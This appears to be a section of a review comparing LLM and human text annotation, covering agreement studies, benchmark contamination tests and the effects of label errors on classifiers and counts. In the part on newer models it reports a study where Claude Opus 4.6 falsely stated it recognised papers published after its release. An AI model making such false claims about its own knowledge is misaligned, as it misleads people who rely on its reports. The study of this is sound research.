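In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) used better-educated annotators and longer texts. The 210 articles averaged about 500 words and covered a Spanish programme that paid local governments' overdue bills. The five tasks were listing the municipalities mentioned, counting them, deciding whether the article criticised the municipal government, identifying who made the criticism, and identifying whom it targeted.

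The researchers set the reference labels themselves. One of them labelled every article, a second researcher or a trained assistant repeated the work, and others settled the differences. The second coder matched the first on 82% to 91% of articles, depending on the task. The second coder received the first coder's labels along with the articles, so fully independent coders might have agreed less.

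The models were compared with 146 students at a Spanish business school, whose average age was 19 and who normally labelled three articles each for course credit. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the articles without any labelled examples. All four did better than the students on all five tasks, which agrees with Gilardi and colleagues' result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, though often only slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo. The weakest result came from GPT-3.5 when naming the source of a criticism, where its lead over the students was not statistically significant.

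| Question | Two experts agreed | Two students agreed | Two runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the article criticise the municipal government? | 91.4% | 58.1% | 100.0% |
| Who makes the criticism? | 84.3% | 36.7% | 98.6% |
| Whom does it target? | 84.3% | 35.2% | 98.6% |

The experts could give several answers to the last two questions, but the students could give only one, so those rows are less comparable than the first. Still, two students gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question only 58% of the time.

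Carelessness is one possible reason, since the students earned credit for finishing the task and passing two attention checks, not for correct answers. But the median student spent about 17 minutes on three articles, long enough to read them. Lack of knowledge probably mattered more. An article may name a critic without saying that she belongs to the opposition, and readers can easily confuse Barcelona's city council with the provincial administration. The students also had little practice, and they did better on their second article than on their first.

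Bermejo and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the better half of the students. This favoured the students, because the researchers chose them by their scores on the same articles. These students roughly matched GPT-3.5 but still did worse than the other three models.

The models did not clearly perform as well as the experts. On the first three tasks, where the models and human annotators had the same guidelines, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the reference labels on at least 70% of articles. On those tasks, the experts agreed with one another 82% to 91% of the time.

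Recent models have also outperformed student assistants who had a proper manual. In *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* (Hudde and Taflinger, 2026), two master's-level assistants and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral coded 1,419 survey answers about dating supporters of the other US party. The 15 codes separated, for example, people who would refuse because of different values from those who feared arguments. The most advanced models agreed with the reference codes more often than the assistants did, and adding 200 coded answers to the prompt improved agreement further.

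The reference labels in that study came from the two researchers who devised the codes. They coded the answers independently, discussed their differences and revised the scheme until they agreed. The assistants and the models had to work from the resulting manual, which was about two pages long. The comparison therefore measures whether the assistants or the models applied the scheme more as the two researchers would, but not how often another pair of researchers would have reached the same labels.

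### Seventeen news topics

*LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* tested GPT-4o on news articles in Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian. The labels were the 17 main topics of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets standards for news data. One trained annotator read each article and assigned the reference label, using the same label descriptions as the model. Measured against these reference labels, GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 0.731 on 1,129 articles.

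That is lower than the scores of about 0.9 on AG News, but people also found the task hard. A second annotator labelled 339 of the articles. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works with more than two annotators and with ordered scales. Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The last column below converts alpha into percentage agreement, assuming that the topics were equally common, which was roughly true of this sample.

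| Pair | Alpha | Approximate share of identical labels |
|---|---|---|
| First and second annotator | 0.728 | 74% |
| First annotator and GPT-4o | 0.693 | 71% |
| Second annotator and GPT-4o | 0.752 | 77% |
| First annotator, labelling the articles twice | 0.796 | 81% |
| GPT-4o, labelling the articles twice | 0.934 | 94% |

With only 339 articles, the differences between the first three rows could be due to chance. If the first annotator's labels were treated as correct, the second annotator's accuracy would be about 74%, only slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

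Part of the shortfall comes from the first annotator's inconsistency, shown in the fourth row. When labelling the same articles again, this annotator reproduced only about 81% of the original labels. If about 10% of the labels in each round were slips, a labeller who always gave the annotator's considered answer would match only about 90% of the reference.

The selection of articles affects the result in ways that are hard to measure. The researchers used GPT-4o's own labels to pick similar numbers of articles per topic, so rare topics such as weather had about as much weight as politics. They also removed 70 articles that the first annotator found unsuitable, mostly because they had no clear topic. People and the model would probably have agreed less on those articles.

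### Sentiment and sarcasm

Researchers can also compare people and models without deciding which answers are right. In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) asked 33 academics at a conference in Spain, most with doctorates, to rate 100 short texts on five-point scales. The researchers wrote the texts or adapted them from existing datasets, with 25 each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, rated the same texts.

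| Scale | Alpha among people | Alpha among models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These figures show agreement within each group, not between people and models. Higher agreement among models isn't necessarily better, since they may make the same mistakes. To compare the groups, Bojić and colleagues used average ratings. The averages for sentiment were nearly identical (3.19 for people and 3.22 for models), while people rated emotional intensity higher (3.44 against 3.19). But two labellers can have the same average and still disagree about many texts.

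The sentiment texts were also unusually easy. One of the positive ones begins "I absolutely love this place!" An alpha of 0.95 on such sentences doesn't measure how closely people would agree on faintly positive phrases like those in SST-2.

The sarcasm figure of 0.25 probably makes the task look harder than it was. Alpha compares the disagreement about each text with the spread of all the ratings, and people's sarcasm ratings were less spread out than their sentiment ratings (standard deviations of 1.07 and 1.60). Llama 3.1 also gave nearly every text in the sarcasm set a 4. If the sarcasm ratings had been as spread out as the sentiment ratings, with the same disagreement about each text, the human alpha would have been about 0.66. That is still below the 0.95 for sentiment, because people did disagree more about sarcasm.

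*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, February 2026) reports a far more favourable result on sarcasm. Its benchmark, ContentBench, has five labels for comments on academic research, including genuine praise and sarcastic critique. The best low-cost models labelled 97% to 99.8% of 1,000 posts correctly. Each of the ten best models recognised at least 96% of the 500 sarcastic posts chosen because GPT-3.5 had misread them.

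Despite its title, the study doesn't compare models with human coders. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. Both models and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled them, and Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed. This removed posts that might have divided the strongest models, which makes high scores for similar models more likely. Haman checked every label but recruited no other coders, so the study didn't measure agreement between humans. Haman therefore describes the results as agreement with a documented procedure, not as proof that models equal trained coders.

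The benchmark is more useful for comparing models. Across all 59 models, average recall was 52% for sarcastic critique and at least 93% for each of the other labels. Only 12 models correctly labelled a sarcastic post praising a finding that holds up "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". Llama 3.2 3B, which runs on an ordinary computer, correctly labelled only 4% of the harder sarcastic posts. One model's results on sarcasm are therefore weak evidence of how another will perform.

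### Two blind labels for every Nepali sentence

Unlike ContentBench, *NEPSEE* (October 2026) has two human labels for every sentence. Two annotators each labelled 5,614 sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists, without seeing each other's labels or a model's. They used a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, plus "don't know".

The two annotators chose the same point on the scale for only 49.5% of sentences (kappa 0.289), excluding "don't know" answers. When the researchers reduced the scale to negative, neutral and positive, agreement rose to 65.5% (kappa 0.465). Most of the disagreements were about whether a sentence was neutral. One annotator used the neutral label for 45.0% of sentences, and the other for 29.5%. They gave opposite labels, one positive and one negative, to only 2.4% of sentences.

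The benchmark keeps only the sentences on which the two agreed about direction. This removed 1,704 sentences, about a third of those with two usable labels. The three-class scores, which were too close to separate Claude Opus 5.5 from the encoder NepBERTa, therefore come from the easier part of the data. The selection also removed most of the sentences that test whether a model can tell neutral from mildly positive, a distinction that LLMs often got wrong in other datasets.

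On the five-point scale, Claude's lead over NepBERTa was larger and statistically significant, with a macro-F1 of 0.838 against 0.721. If the two annotators' labels differed only in strength, either counted as correct. NepBERTa's training data had 14 sentences labelled only "strongly negative" and 43 labelled only "strongly positive", so the model had little chance to learn those classes, while Claude needed no training examples for them.

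The formula applied to ChatGPT gives a better result for Claude, which matched 89.1% of the agreed three-class labels in the test set. If Claude also sided with one of the two annotators on at least half of the disputed sentences, it would agree with a typical annotator on 67% to 76% of all sentences. The two annotators agreed with each other on 65.5%. The upper end of Claude's range is more likely, because nearly all the disputes were between neutral and one direction, so Claude could disagree with both annotators only by choosing the opposite direction. Matching the annotators' agreement with each other is a low standard, though, and two people are too few to show what Nepali readers in general would choose.

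### German news and climate policy

For *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, Puschmann and Meyer (2026) collected 36,320 human coding decisions on German news. Coders worked from detailed instructions on three tasks. They decided whether a text was political, whether an article concerned a given issue, such as inflation or the invasion of Ukraine, and whether a paragraph supported, opposed or was neutral towards climate protests, a speed limit or compulsory heat pumps.

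| | Political or not | Issue present or not | Stance on climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders per text | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Alpha among coders | 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.54 to 0.62 |
| Reference label | Texts on which all agreed | Texts on which both agreed | Majority vote |
| Texts tested | 944 | 2,390 | 264 |
| GPT-4o accuracy | 89% | 88% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet accuracy | 87% | 87% | 76% |
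| Llama 3.3 70B accuracy | 88% | 86% | 72% |
| Small model trained on the labels | 91% | 88% | 62% |

Puschmann and Meyer conclude that small models are good enough for the simpler tasks, while LLMs are worth their cost for stance. The LLMs came closest to human performance on stance, even though their accuracy was lowest there.

On the first two tasks, the LLMs missed more than a tenth of the labels on which all the coders had agreed. GPT-4o applied the "political" label too often and the issue labels too rarely. It found 96% of the political texts, but about one in seven of the texts it labeled political were not political, according to the coders. The coding rules were fairly narrow and usually required an explicit mention of political actors or topics, so a model using the everyday meaning of "political" would overuse the label. When GPT-4o labeled an issue as present, it was right 98%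 of the time, but it found only 84% of the articles in which an issue was present.

On stance, an alpha of about 0.58 means two coders would have chosen the same label roughly 72% of the time. A typical coder must then have matched the majority on at least 79% of paragraphs, compared with 75% or 76% for the two best models. But each coder's own vote helped form the majority, an advantage the models did not have. The models may therefore have been about as good as an individual coder, although 264 paragraphs are too few to be sure.

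### What separates the tasks near human agreement

The table shows how often two people agreed and how often a model would agree with one of them. The model percentages and the human percentages in the third to fifth rows are estimates based on the published accuracy or alpha.

| Task | Model | Two people | Model and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali sentiment, three classes | Claude Opus 5.5 | 66% | 67% to 76% |
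| Relevance of tweets and articles | GPT-3.5 | 79% | 57% to 76% |
| Seventeen news topics | GPT-4o | 74% | 71% to 77% |
| German news, political or not | GPT-4o | 92% | 87% |
| German news, five issues | GPT-4o | 96% | 86% |

GPT-4o matched people on the topics they disagreed about but fell short on the German tasks, where people nearly always agreed. When people agree less with each other, a model can more easily agree with them as often as they do with each other. A model that reaches this level may understand the text well, or the task may be one that nobody can do consistently. The table includes both old and new models, and a 2026 model might do better on the German tasks.

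Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide the broadest evidence with recent models. They took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all PhD students, coded every text, as did 13 LLMs ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In addition, 165 crowd workers did the same tasks, and all the annotators used the same codebooks.

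Apart from one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the PhD students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The LLMs also agreed with the students more on studies where the students agreed more with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the students much less often than the LLMs did. Gilardi and colleagues' finding that a model outperformed crowd workers therefore held up with newer models, which this time also matched the students.

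The set-up may explain why these models did better compared with people than GPT-4o did on the German news. Nakamura and colleagues did not discuss difficult cases or agree on interpretations before coding, because the LLMs would not have had that information. In many annotation projects, coders do have these discussions, so their agreement partly reflects rules that aren't in the written instructions. A model given only the codebook can't follow those rules.

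The study's human coders were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing and were not experts on all 14 subjects. They also drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, which might have made the wording easier for LLMs to follow. A separate check on three studies with original, more detailed codebooks gave similar results.

When the PhD students disagreed about a text, the LLMs and crowd workers also disagreed more. Clarifying one vague codebook increased agreement among the people and between people and LLMs, so some of the disagreement came from the instructions rather than labellers' mistakes.

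Some IPTC topics were hard for everyone, and others mainly for GPT-4o. Sport and weather had an alpha above 0.90 for both people and GPT-4o. "Economy, business and finance" was difficult for all of them, with an average alpha of only 0.43. An encoder trained on GPT-4o's labels often put stories about sales of technology products under science and technology, a confusion that human annotators and LLMs also show on AG News. But on religion, society, and lifestyle and leisure, the two annotators agreed with each other far more than with GPT-4o. They had the same label descriptions as the model, so the descriptions alone can't explain the difference. GPT-4o's labels for those topics need checking, even though its overall agreement was close to human.

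## Whether the models had already seen the benchmarks

IMDb has been public since 2011, and AG News and DBpedia-14 since 2015. Companies train LLMs on text from much of the web, so the training data may include the test items, or even their gold labels. Researchers call this contamination. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) predicts that most, if not all, public test sets will eventually end up in common training data. A model that has memorized a label doesn't have to infer it from the text, so its score may overstate how well it would label new texts.

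### Three kinds of exposure

| What the model saw in training | AG News | IMDb | DBpedia-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone | The story on a news site | The review, quoted without its stars | The abstract, copied to another site |
| The text with its gold label | A copy of the dataset | A copy of the dataset | A copy of the dataset |
| A related page that reveals the answer | The story in a site's business section | The review beside its star rating | The Wikipedia article with its infobox |

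Having seen the text alone should matter least, because nothing in a story about Charles Schwab shows that AG News labels it Sci/Tech.

A model trained on a copy of the dataset could memorise the labels of the test items, or it could learn the dataset's conventions from the training items. Li and Flanigan (2023) argue in *Task Contamination* that a model that has seen training examples of a task is no longer zero-shot. On AG News, such a model would share some of the fine-tuned encoders' advantage, because it would have seen how the search engine categorised its stories.

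Exposure through related pages is the hardest to prevent, because deleting every copy of the IMDb dataset from the training data still leaves the reviews and their star ratings on the original site. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched web text for benchmark questions and found that papers and blogs also leak items by printing them as examples. Most of the leaks it found contained both the question and the answer word for word.

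### Asking a model to complete an item

Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so they look for signs of memory in its answers. The best-known test is by Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*. It has four steps:

1. Draw ten random items from one part of a dataset, such as the AG News test set.
2. Give the model the name of the dataset, the part, the item's gold label and the beginning of its text, and ask it to finish the text exactly as in the dataset.
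3. Compare the completion with the real ending. GPT-4, guided by a few examples of human judgements, decides whether the two match exactly, nearly or not at all.
4. Count that part of the dataset as contaminated if at least one completion matches exactly or at least two match nearly.

GPT-4 met this standard on both the training and test sets of AG News, but only on the training set of IMDb. GPT-3.5 didn't meet it on either dataset. Two human experts who read the completions reached the same conclusions about these datasets. As a check, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on some AG News training stories. It then reproduced at least one of them exactly.

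They also measured how much naming the dataset in the prompt helped GPT-4 complete the texts. On AG News test stories, the overlap between GPT-4's completions and the real endings was 0.16 with a general prompt and 0.37 with a prompt that named the dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1. On IMDb test reviews, it was 0.16 with both prompts. News sites don't mention AG News, so the increase suggests that GPT-4 had seen a copy of the dataset as well as the stories. But the paper's example of a general prompt also leaves out the request for an exact match, which could explain part of the difference.

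Naming the dataset in the prompt may affect ordinary scores too. Valdes Gonzalez's AG News prompt included the name, which could help a model recall anything it had stored about that dataset. Running the same prompt without the name would be an easy way to check.

### Asking a model to pick the original wording

A model may be able to identify a text that it can't reproduce, or that it won't reproduce for copyright reasons. Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) therefore uses multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a single letter. Each question lists the original item, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced words with synonyms, and the option "none of these", and the model has to pick the exact wording from the dataset.

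Models tend to favour certain answer letters, so the researchers first run the quiz with reworded versions only. They then put the original in the positions the model rarely chose and report the best result. The table gives the share of 100 test items that each method flagged. Ranges show the quiz result with and without a correction for guessing.

| Model | AG News, completion | AG News, quiz | IMDb, completion | IMDb, quiz |
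|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 91% | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 80% to 82% | 0% | 46% to 55% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 17% to 23% | 0% | 4% to 14% |

The quiz may overstate how much of the benchmarks the models had seen. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) points out that the reworded versions often read less naturally than the original, so a model could pick the original by its style. Golchin and Surdeanu partly address this by testing GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on two datasets from 2023 that neither model had seen. The models picked the original at most 5% of the time. But the test didn't include GPT-4, which wrote the rewordings and may be better at noticing them.

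Neither test shows that a model has learned the labels, because the completion prompt supplies the gold label and the quiz attaches the same label to every version of the text. Golchin and Surdeanu assume that a model trained on an item was also trained on its label, but the training data could have included the same story from a news site, without the label.

### What a positive or negative result proves

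A long, exact completion is strong evidence that the model saw the text or something very close to it, but it doesn't prove that the model saw the dataset. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, found passages that the models could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages, because near-copies and shorter fragments remained in the data and some passages, such as counting sequences, were predictable. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the share to about 1%. Many news sites print the same agency reports, so AG News stories are likely to have near-copies across the web.

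A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Li and Flanigan found eight SST-2 examples in Alpaca's training data, yet Alpaca didn't produce any when they asked it for examples of the task. Small samples can also miss rare matches. Samuel and colleagues ran the completion test on ten items from each part of AG News and IMDb and found no matches for GPT-4, Claude 3 or Llama 3. The same version of GPT-4 had produced matches in the test a year earlier. If GPT-4 can complete 3% of AG News test stories, a sample of ten will contain none of them 74% of the time, so the two results don't conflict.

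Samuel and colleagues compared five methods of detecting whether a model has already seen a benchmark and found that they hardly agreed. The strongest correlation between any two was 0.32. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on known shares of six other benchmarks, none of the methods' results tracked those shares.

In one of the five, the models saw an IMDb test review and had to pick, from four options, the review that follows it in the dataset. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, Llama 3 86% and Claude 3 65%, while guessing would give 25%. On AG News the figures were 42%, 33% and 28%. The models may remember the IMDb files, or they may have picked the review that discusses the same film, since IMDb has up to 30 reviews of each film and the files may keep those reviews together.

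### Newer models

The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Later studies use other material, but they show which kinds of evidence to trust.

Asking a model whether it recognises a text is unreliable. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Konan et al., 2026), Claude models reviewed papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 stated in 19 of 284 reviews that it recognised the paper, but all 19 papers had first appeared online three to nine months after the model's release. Details that a researcher can check, such as an author's name, are better evidence. Given only the titles of 60 older papers, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28, and every first author it named was correct.

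In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) propose testing open-weight models for memorisation by adding examples from a dataset to the prompt. The examples usually make a model more confident on a dataset it hasn't seen, but can make it less confident on one it has memorised, because they disrupt the memorised pattern. The researchers report strong evidence of memorisation in models whose developers don't disclose their training data.

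Current models also contain a lot of information about films, which could help them label IMDb reviews they haven't memorised. If a lukewarm review names a film that most people hated, the film's reputation makes a negative rating more likely. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 answered 39% to 41% of questions correctly when given only a film's title and year, compared with about 25% for guessing.

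### How much contamination raises scores

Evidence that a model has seen a dataset doesn't show how much its score rose as a result. The most direct way to measure that increase is to put test items into the training data on purpose.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, compared small GPT-2 models trained with and without contamination from SST-2. Accuracy was 48.3% without contamination, 54.9% after training on the texts, and 51.0% after training on the texts with their labels. All three scores are below the 55.8% that a program would get by always answering "positive", so the gains of three to seven points show little about models that can do the task.

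Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, tested separately whether a model remembers labels it has seen and whether it benefits from them. They trained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with copies of labelled sentences from SST-5, then fine-tuned it on the SST-5 task. They measured memory by comparing how often BERT could fill in the missing label for sentences it had seen and sentences it hadn't, and benefit by comparing its accuracy on the same two groups after fine-tuning.

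With 200 copies of each sentence, the memory gap was 60 points and the accuracy gap almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, BERT still had a memory gap of 15 points, but the accuracy gap was less than one point. For a larger BERT, the accuracy gap instead grew with the amount of other text, reaching two to four points. Today's LLMs are far larger and train on far more text, so these results don't give a reliable estimate for them.

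Other researchers compare a model's scores on datasets from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Li and Flanigan tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets, including SST-2 but not AG News, IMDb or DBpedia. On the older datasets, the models were much more likely to beat a program that always picks the most common label. The models beat that program by a statistically significant margin in only one of the 51 cases where the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model couldn't produce examples of the task.

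Fine-tuned models did equally well on old and new datasets, so the newer ones weren't harder in general. But the comparison still has a problem, because more datasets count as new for older models, and so the weakest models contribute many of the "new" cases. A higher score also doesn't always require contamination. Alpaca beat LLaMA, the model it was built from, by 14.6 points on SST-2, where the researchers found leaked examples, but also by 24.2 points on a dataset where they found none.

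Recent models do well on labels they are unlikely to have seen. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 0.90 on the agreed sentences in *NEPSEE*, whose labels appeared only in October 2026. In *Supervised Text Classification with LLM-Generated Training Labels*, which used datasets from password-protected archives, GPT-4's median F1 of 0.59 was close to the 0.62 of BERT models trained on 1,000 human labels. However, password protection keeps labels out of training data more reliably than it keeps texts out. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) searched the public training data of the model OLMo-2 and found extensive matches for 21% of the documents in an unpublished collection.

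These results show that LLMs can classify text without having seen the labels, but they don't measure how many points contamination adds to a benchmark score. Measuring that requires comparing old and new texts of equal difficulty. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) tried such a comparison on a different task, extracting facts from news documents. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were 7 to 11 points more accurate on 27 documents published after the models' training cutoffs than on the full set, probably because the newer articles had a more uniform structure.

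Sada and colleagues have the most suggestive result for sentiment. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy was about 25 points lower on their less exposed sentiment task, which uses financial posts, than on Amazon reviews. The drop was only 6.5 points for naive Bayes, which can't have memorised anything from the web. But the financial task has a neutral class, and naive Bayes had labelled examples showing where neutral begins. The LLM's larger drop could come from lacking such examples rather than from having memorised less of the financial task.

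For IMDb, a researcher could make a fair comparison by collecting reviews written after a model's training cutoff and labelling them by the original rule, which excludes reviews rated 5 or 6.

### What the scores themselves rule out

A model that had memorised every AG News label would score close to 100%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 91%. This rules out complete recall, though not partial recall. If a model recalls a share s of the labels, spread evenly over the test set, and labels the rest with accuracy a, then:

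score = s + (1 − s) × a

If Claude's accuracy without memory were 85%, it would have to recall about 43% of the labels to score 91.4%.

The quiz results make recall on that scale less likely. GPT-4 picked the original wording of 91% of AG News test items. If it had recalled the labels of all those items and labelled 80% of the rest correctly, its labelling accuracy would have been about 98%. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, reached about 88%. The two models may have had different training data, but the gap suggests that a model can recognise a story without recalling its label.

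The score is less informative about whether Claude had learned the benchmark's labelling conventions. Claude could have learned some of the ways the search engine categorised articles from leaked training items, which would help explain why it did better than the open-weight models. Its score lies between theirs and those of the encoders, which is consistent with having learned some of the conventions, but Claude could also have got the same score by understanding the articles better.

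On IMDb, a model that had memorized every label would also score near 100%, because it would match even the roughly 900 labels that Chong and colleagues' workers rejected. Claude scored 96.5%, slightly below the 97.5% expected of a perfect reader, so reading alone could explain its score, though memory may have contributed. DeBERTa scored 93% without training on IMDb labels, and Claude presumably reads at least as well, so contamination probably added no more than about 3.5 points. That would still be enough to account for Claude's 1.6-point lead over RoBERTa.

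Golchin and Surdeanu's two tests don't cover DBpedia, and neither does Samuel and colleagues' comparison. LLMs have almost certainly been trained on many of the Wikipedia articles behind it, but memory can add little to the score when an abstract states the type, for example by beginning with a description of its subject as a village. Memory matters more when the text doesn't state the type, as with "Inter" in the football report. A high DBpedia score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would identify the type of a company that was founded after the model's training cutoff and is mentioned only by name.

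## What label errors do in use, and how to test a replacement

A wrong label can be harmless when researchers train a classifier on the labels but harmful when they count them, or the reverse. So a researcher can't judge whether a model's labels are good enough for a given use just from knowing that they match 92% of human labels.

### Training a classifier on a model's labels

Running a large model over millions of texts is expensive, so researchers often have it label a thousand or so and train an encoder such as BERT to label the rest. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* tested this on 14 social science tasks from password-protected archives. For each task, the researchers adjusted the prompt using 250 human-labelled texts and had GPT-4 label 1,000 more. They then trained some encoders on GPT-4's labels and others on human labels, and tested them all on another 1,000 human-labelled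 texts. Training on GPT-4's labels instead of human ones lowered F1 by a median of 0.039.

| Encoder | Median F1, 250 human labels | Median F1, 1,000 human labels | Median F1, 1,000 GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| DistilBERT | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The loss of 0.039 is similar to BERT's, but the medians for DistilBERT and RoBERTa fell by 0.10 and 0.13. Still, all three encoders did better with 1,000 GPT-4 labels than with 250 human ones. That comparison is fairer for a small project, because adjusting the prompt had already used 250 human labels.

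The two kinds of training also produced different errors. BERT had a median recall of 0.74 and a median precision of 0.50 when trained on GPT-4's labels, compared with 0.54 and 0.71 when trained on human labels. Combining medians from different tasks gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that BERT marked about one and a half times as many texts positive as the annotators did when trained on GPT-4's labels, and about a quarter fewer than they did when trained on human labels.

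Lu and Smith (2025) found in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* that the loss in accuracy from training on model labels depends heavily on the task. They trained RoBERTa on up to 5,000 texts per dataset, with either gold labels or labels from two small Qwen2.5 models prompted with three examples. The table shows RoBERTa's average accuracy over five training runs.

| Dataset | Gold labels | Labels from the 3B model | Labels from the 7B model |
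|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Shopping (product categories) | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| Party manifestos (political stance) | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Tweets (hateful or offensive language) | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |

On IMDb, the 3B model's labels appeared to be as good as gold ones, but on the shopping data they lowered the score by 30 points. The larger model's labels avoided most of that loss but did worse than the smaller model's on tweets. Both models are tiny by current standards, so these results tell us little about how large the losses would be with a leading model of 2026, but IMDb alone would still be just as poor a guide to how such a model does on other tasks.

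Training on LLM labels also made the results less stable. With gold labels, all five runs agreed on 95% of the shopping items. With the 7B model's labels, they agreed on only 69%, although each run was still about 93% accurate. Since each run got only about 7% of the items wrong but the runs disagreed on 31%, they must have made mostly different mistakes. A majority vote of the five classifiers should remove many of these errors.

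FutureSearch, which sells LLM labelling, reports that a simple classifier lost no accuracy on DBpedia-14 when trained on an LLM's labels instead of the gold labels. The classifier picked the abstracts to be labelled, and the company retrained it after every 20 labels, up to 200. The LLM matched 96.1% of the gold labels. Over ten repeats, the classifier's average accuracy was 80.7% with the LLM's labels and 80.6% with the gold labels.

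This test could hardly have detected any harm from wrong labels. About 8 of the 200 training labels were wrong, while the classifier mislabelled a fifth of the test abstracts, mostly because it had only about 14 training examples per class. Results also varied by about a point between repeats, which could easily have hidden a loss of half a point. Encoders trained on the full dataset score above 99%, and wrong training labels would matter much more at that level.

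### Why errors with a pattern do more damage

Two sets of labels can be equally accurate and still train different classifiers. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 business stories, 100 of which report the earnings of technology companies, and two labellers each get 10% of the stories wrong. The first makes errors at random, so about 90 of the 100 earnings stories still carry the label Business. A classifier trained on these labels learns that such stories are business news, and the wrong labels barely affect it. The second labeller puts every technology earnings story in Sci/Tech and labels the rest correctly. A classifier trained on these labels learns to put new technology earnings stories in Sci/Tech too.

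Random errors are fairly harmless as long as the right label remains the most common one for each kind of text. In encoders trained on AG News, random errors did less harm than human annotators' errors.

Lu and Smith express the point as a sum:

classifier's expected error ≈ distance from the true labels to the LLM's labels + distance from the LLM's labels to what the classifier learned

The distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences between probabilities. Training on more LLM-labelled text reduces the second distance but leaves the first unchanged. Consistent with this, accuracy in Lu and Smith's tests levelled off earlier with LLM labels than with gold ones.

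Researchers can replace the labels that follow a wrong pattern, if they can find them. Lu and Smith first substituted gold labels for those the 7B model was least certain about, but accuracy on the shopping data didn't improve (91.8%, against 92.7% without replacements). They then prompted the model several times with different examples and replaced the labels that changed. This raised accuracy to 95.1% on the shopping data and from 71.5% to 81.6% on the manifestos. Certainty may have been a poor guide because a model can assign high confidence to labels that follow a mistaken rule. Changing the examples exposes cases where the rule is unstable, but the model has to label every text several times.

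### How errors shift a count

Even a few errors can distort an estimate such as the share of a newspaper's stories that concern business. Let p be the true share, r the share of business stories that the model catches, and f the share of other stories that it wrongly labels Business. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the share that the labels will report:

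reported share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

If 20% of the stories are about business, and the model correctly labels 90% of those but also labels 5% of the others as business, the estimated share of business stories is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.22, or 22%. The estimate is too high, although 94% of the labels are correct, because the model misses business stories equal to 2% of the total and adds false ones equal to 4%.

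With the same two error rates, the size and even the direction of the distortion depend on the true share.

| True share | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 22.0% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 73.0% |

The errors cancel out only when a third of the stories are about business. GPT-4o missed many positive items on SST-2, so the positive share would be 44% by its labels, compared with 56% by the gold labels.

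Label errors do the most harm when a class is rare. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest measure the share of views that go to content breaking the site's rules. If that share is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of what it flags is harmless. They therefore write their prompts first to avoid false positives and then to catch as many violations as possible.

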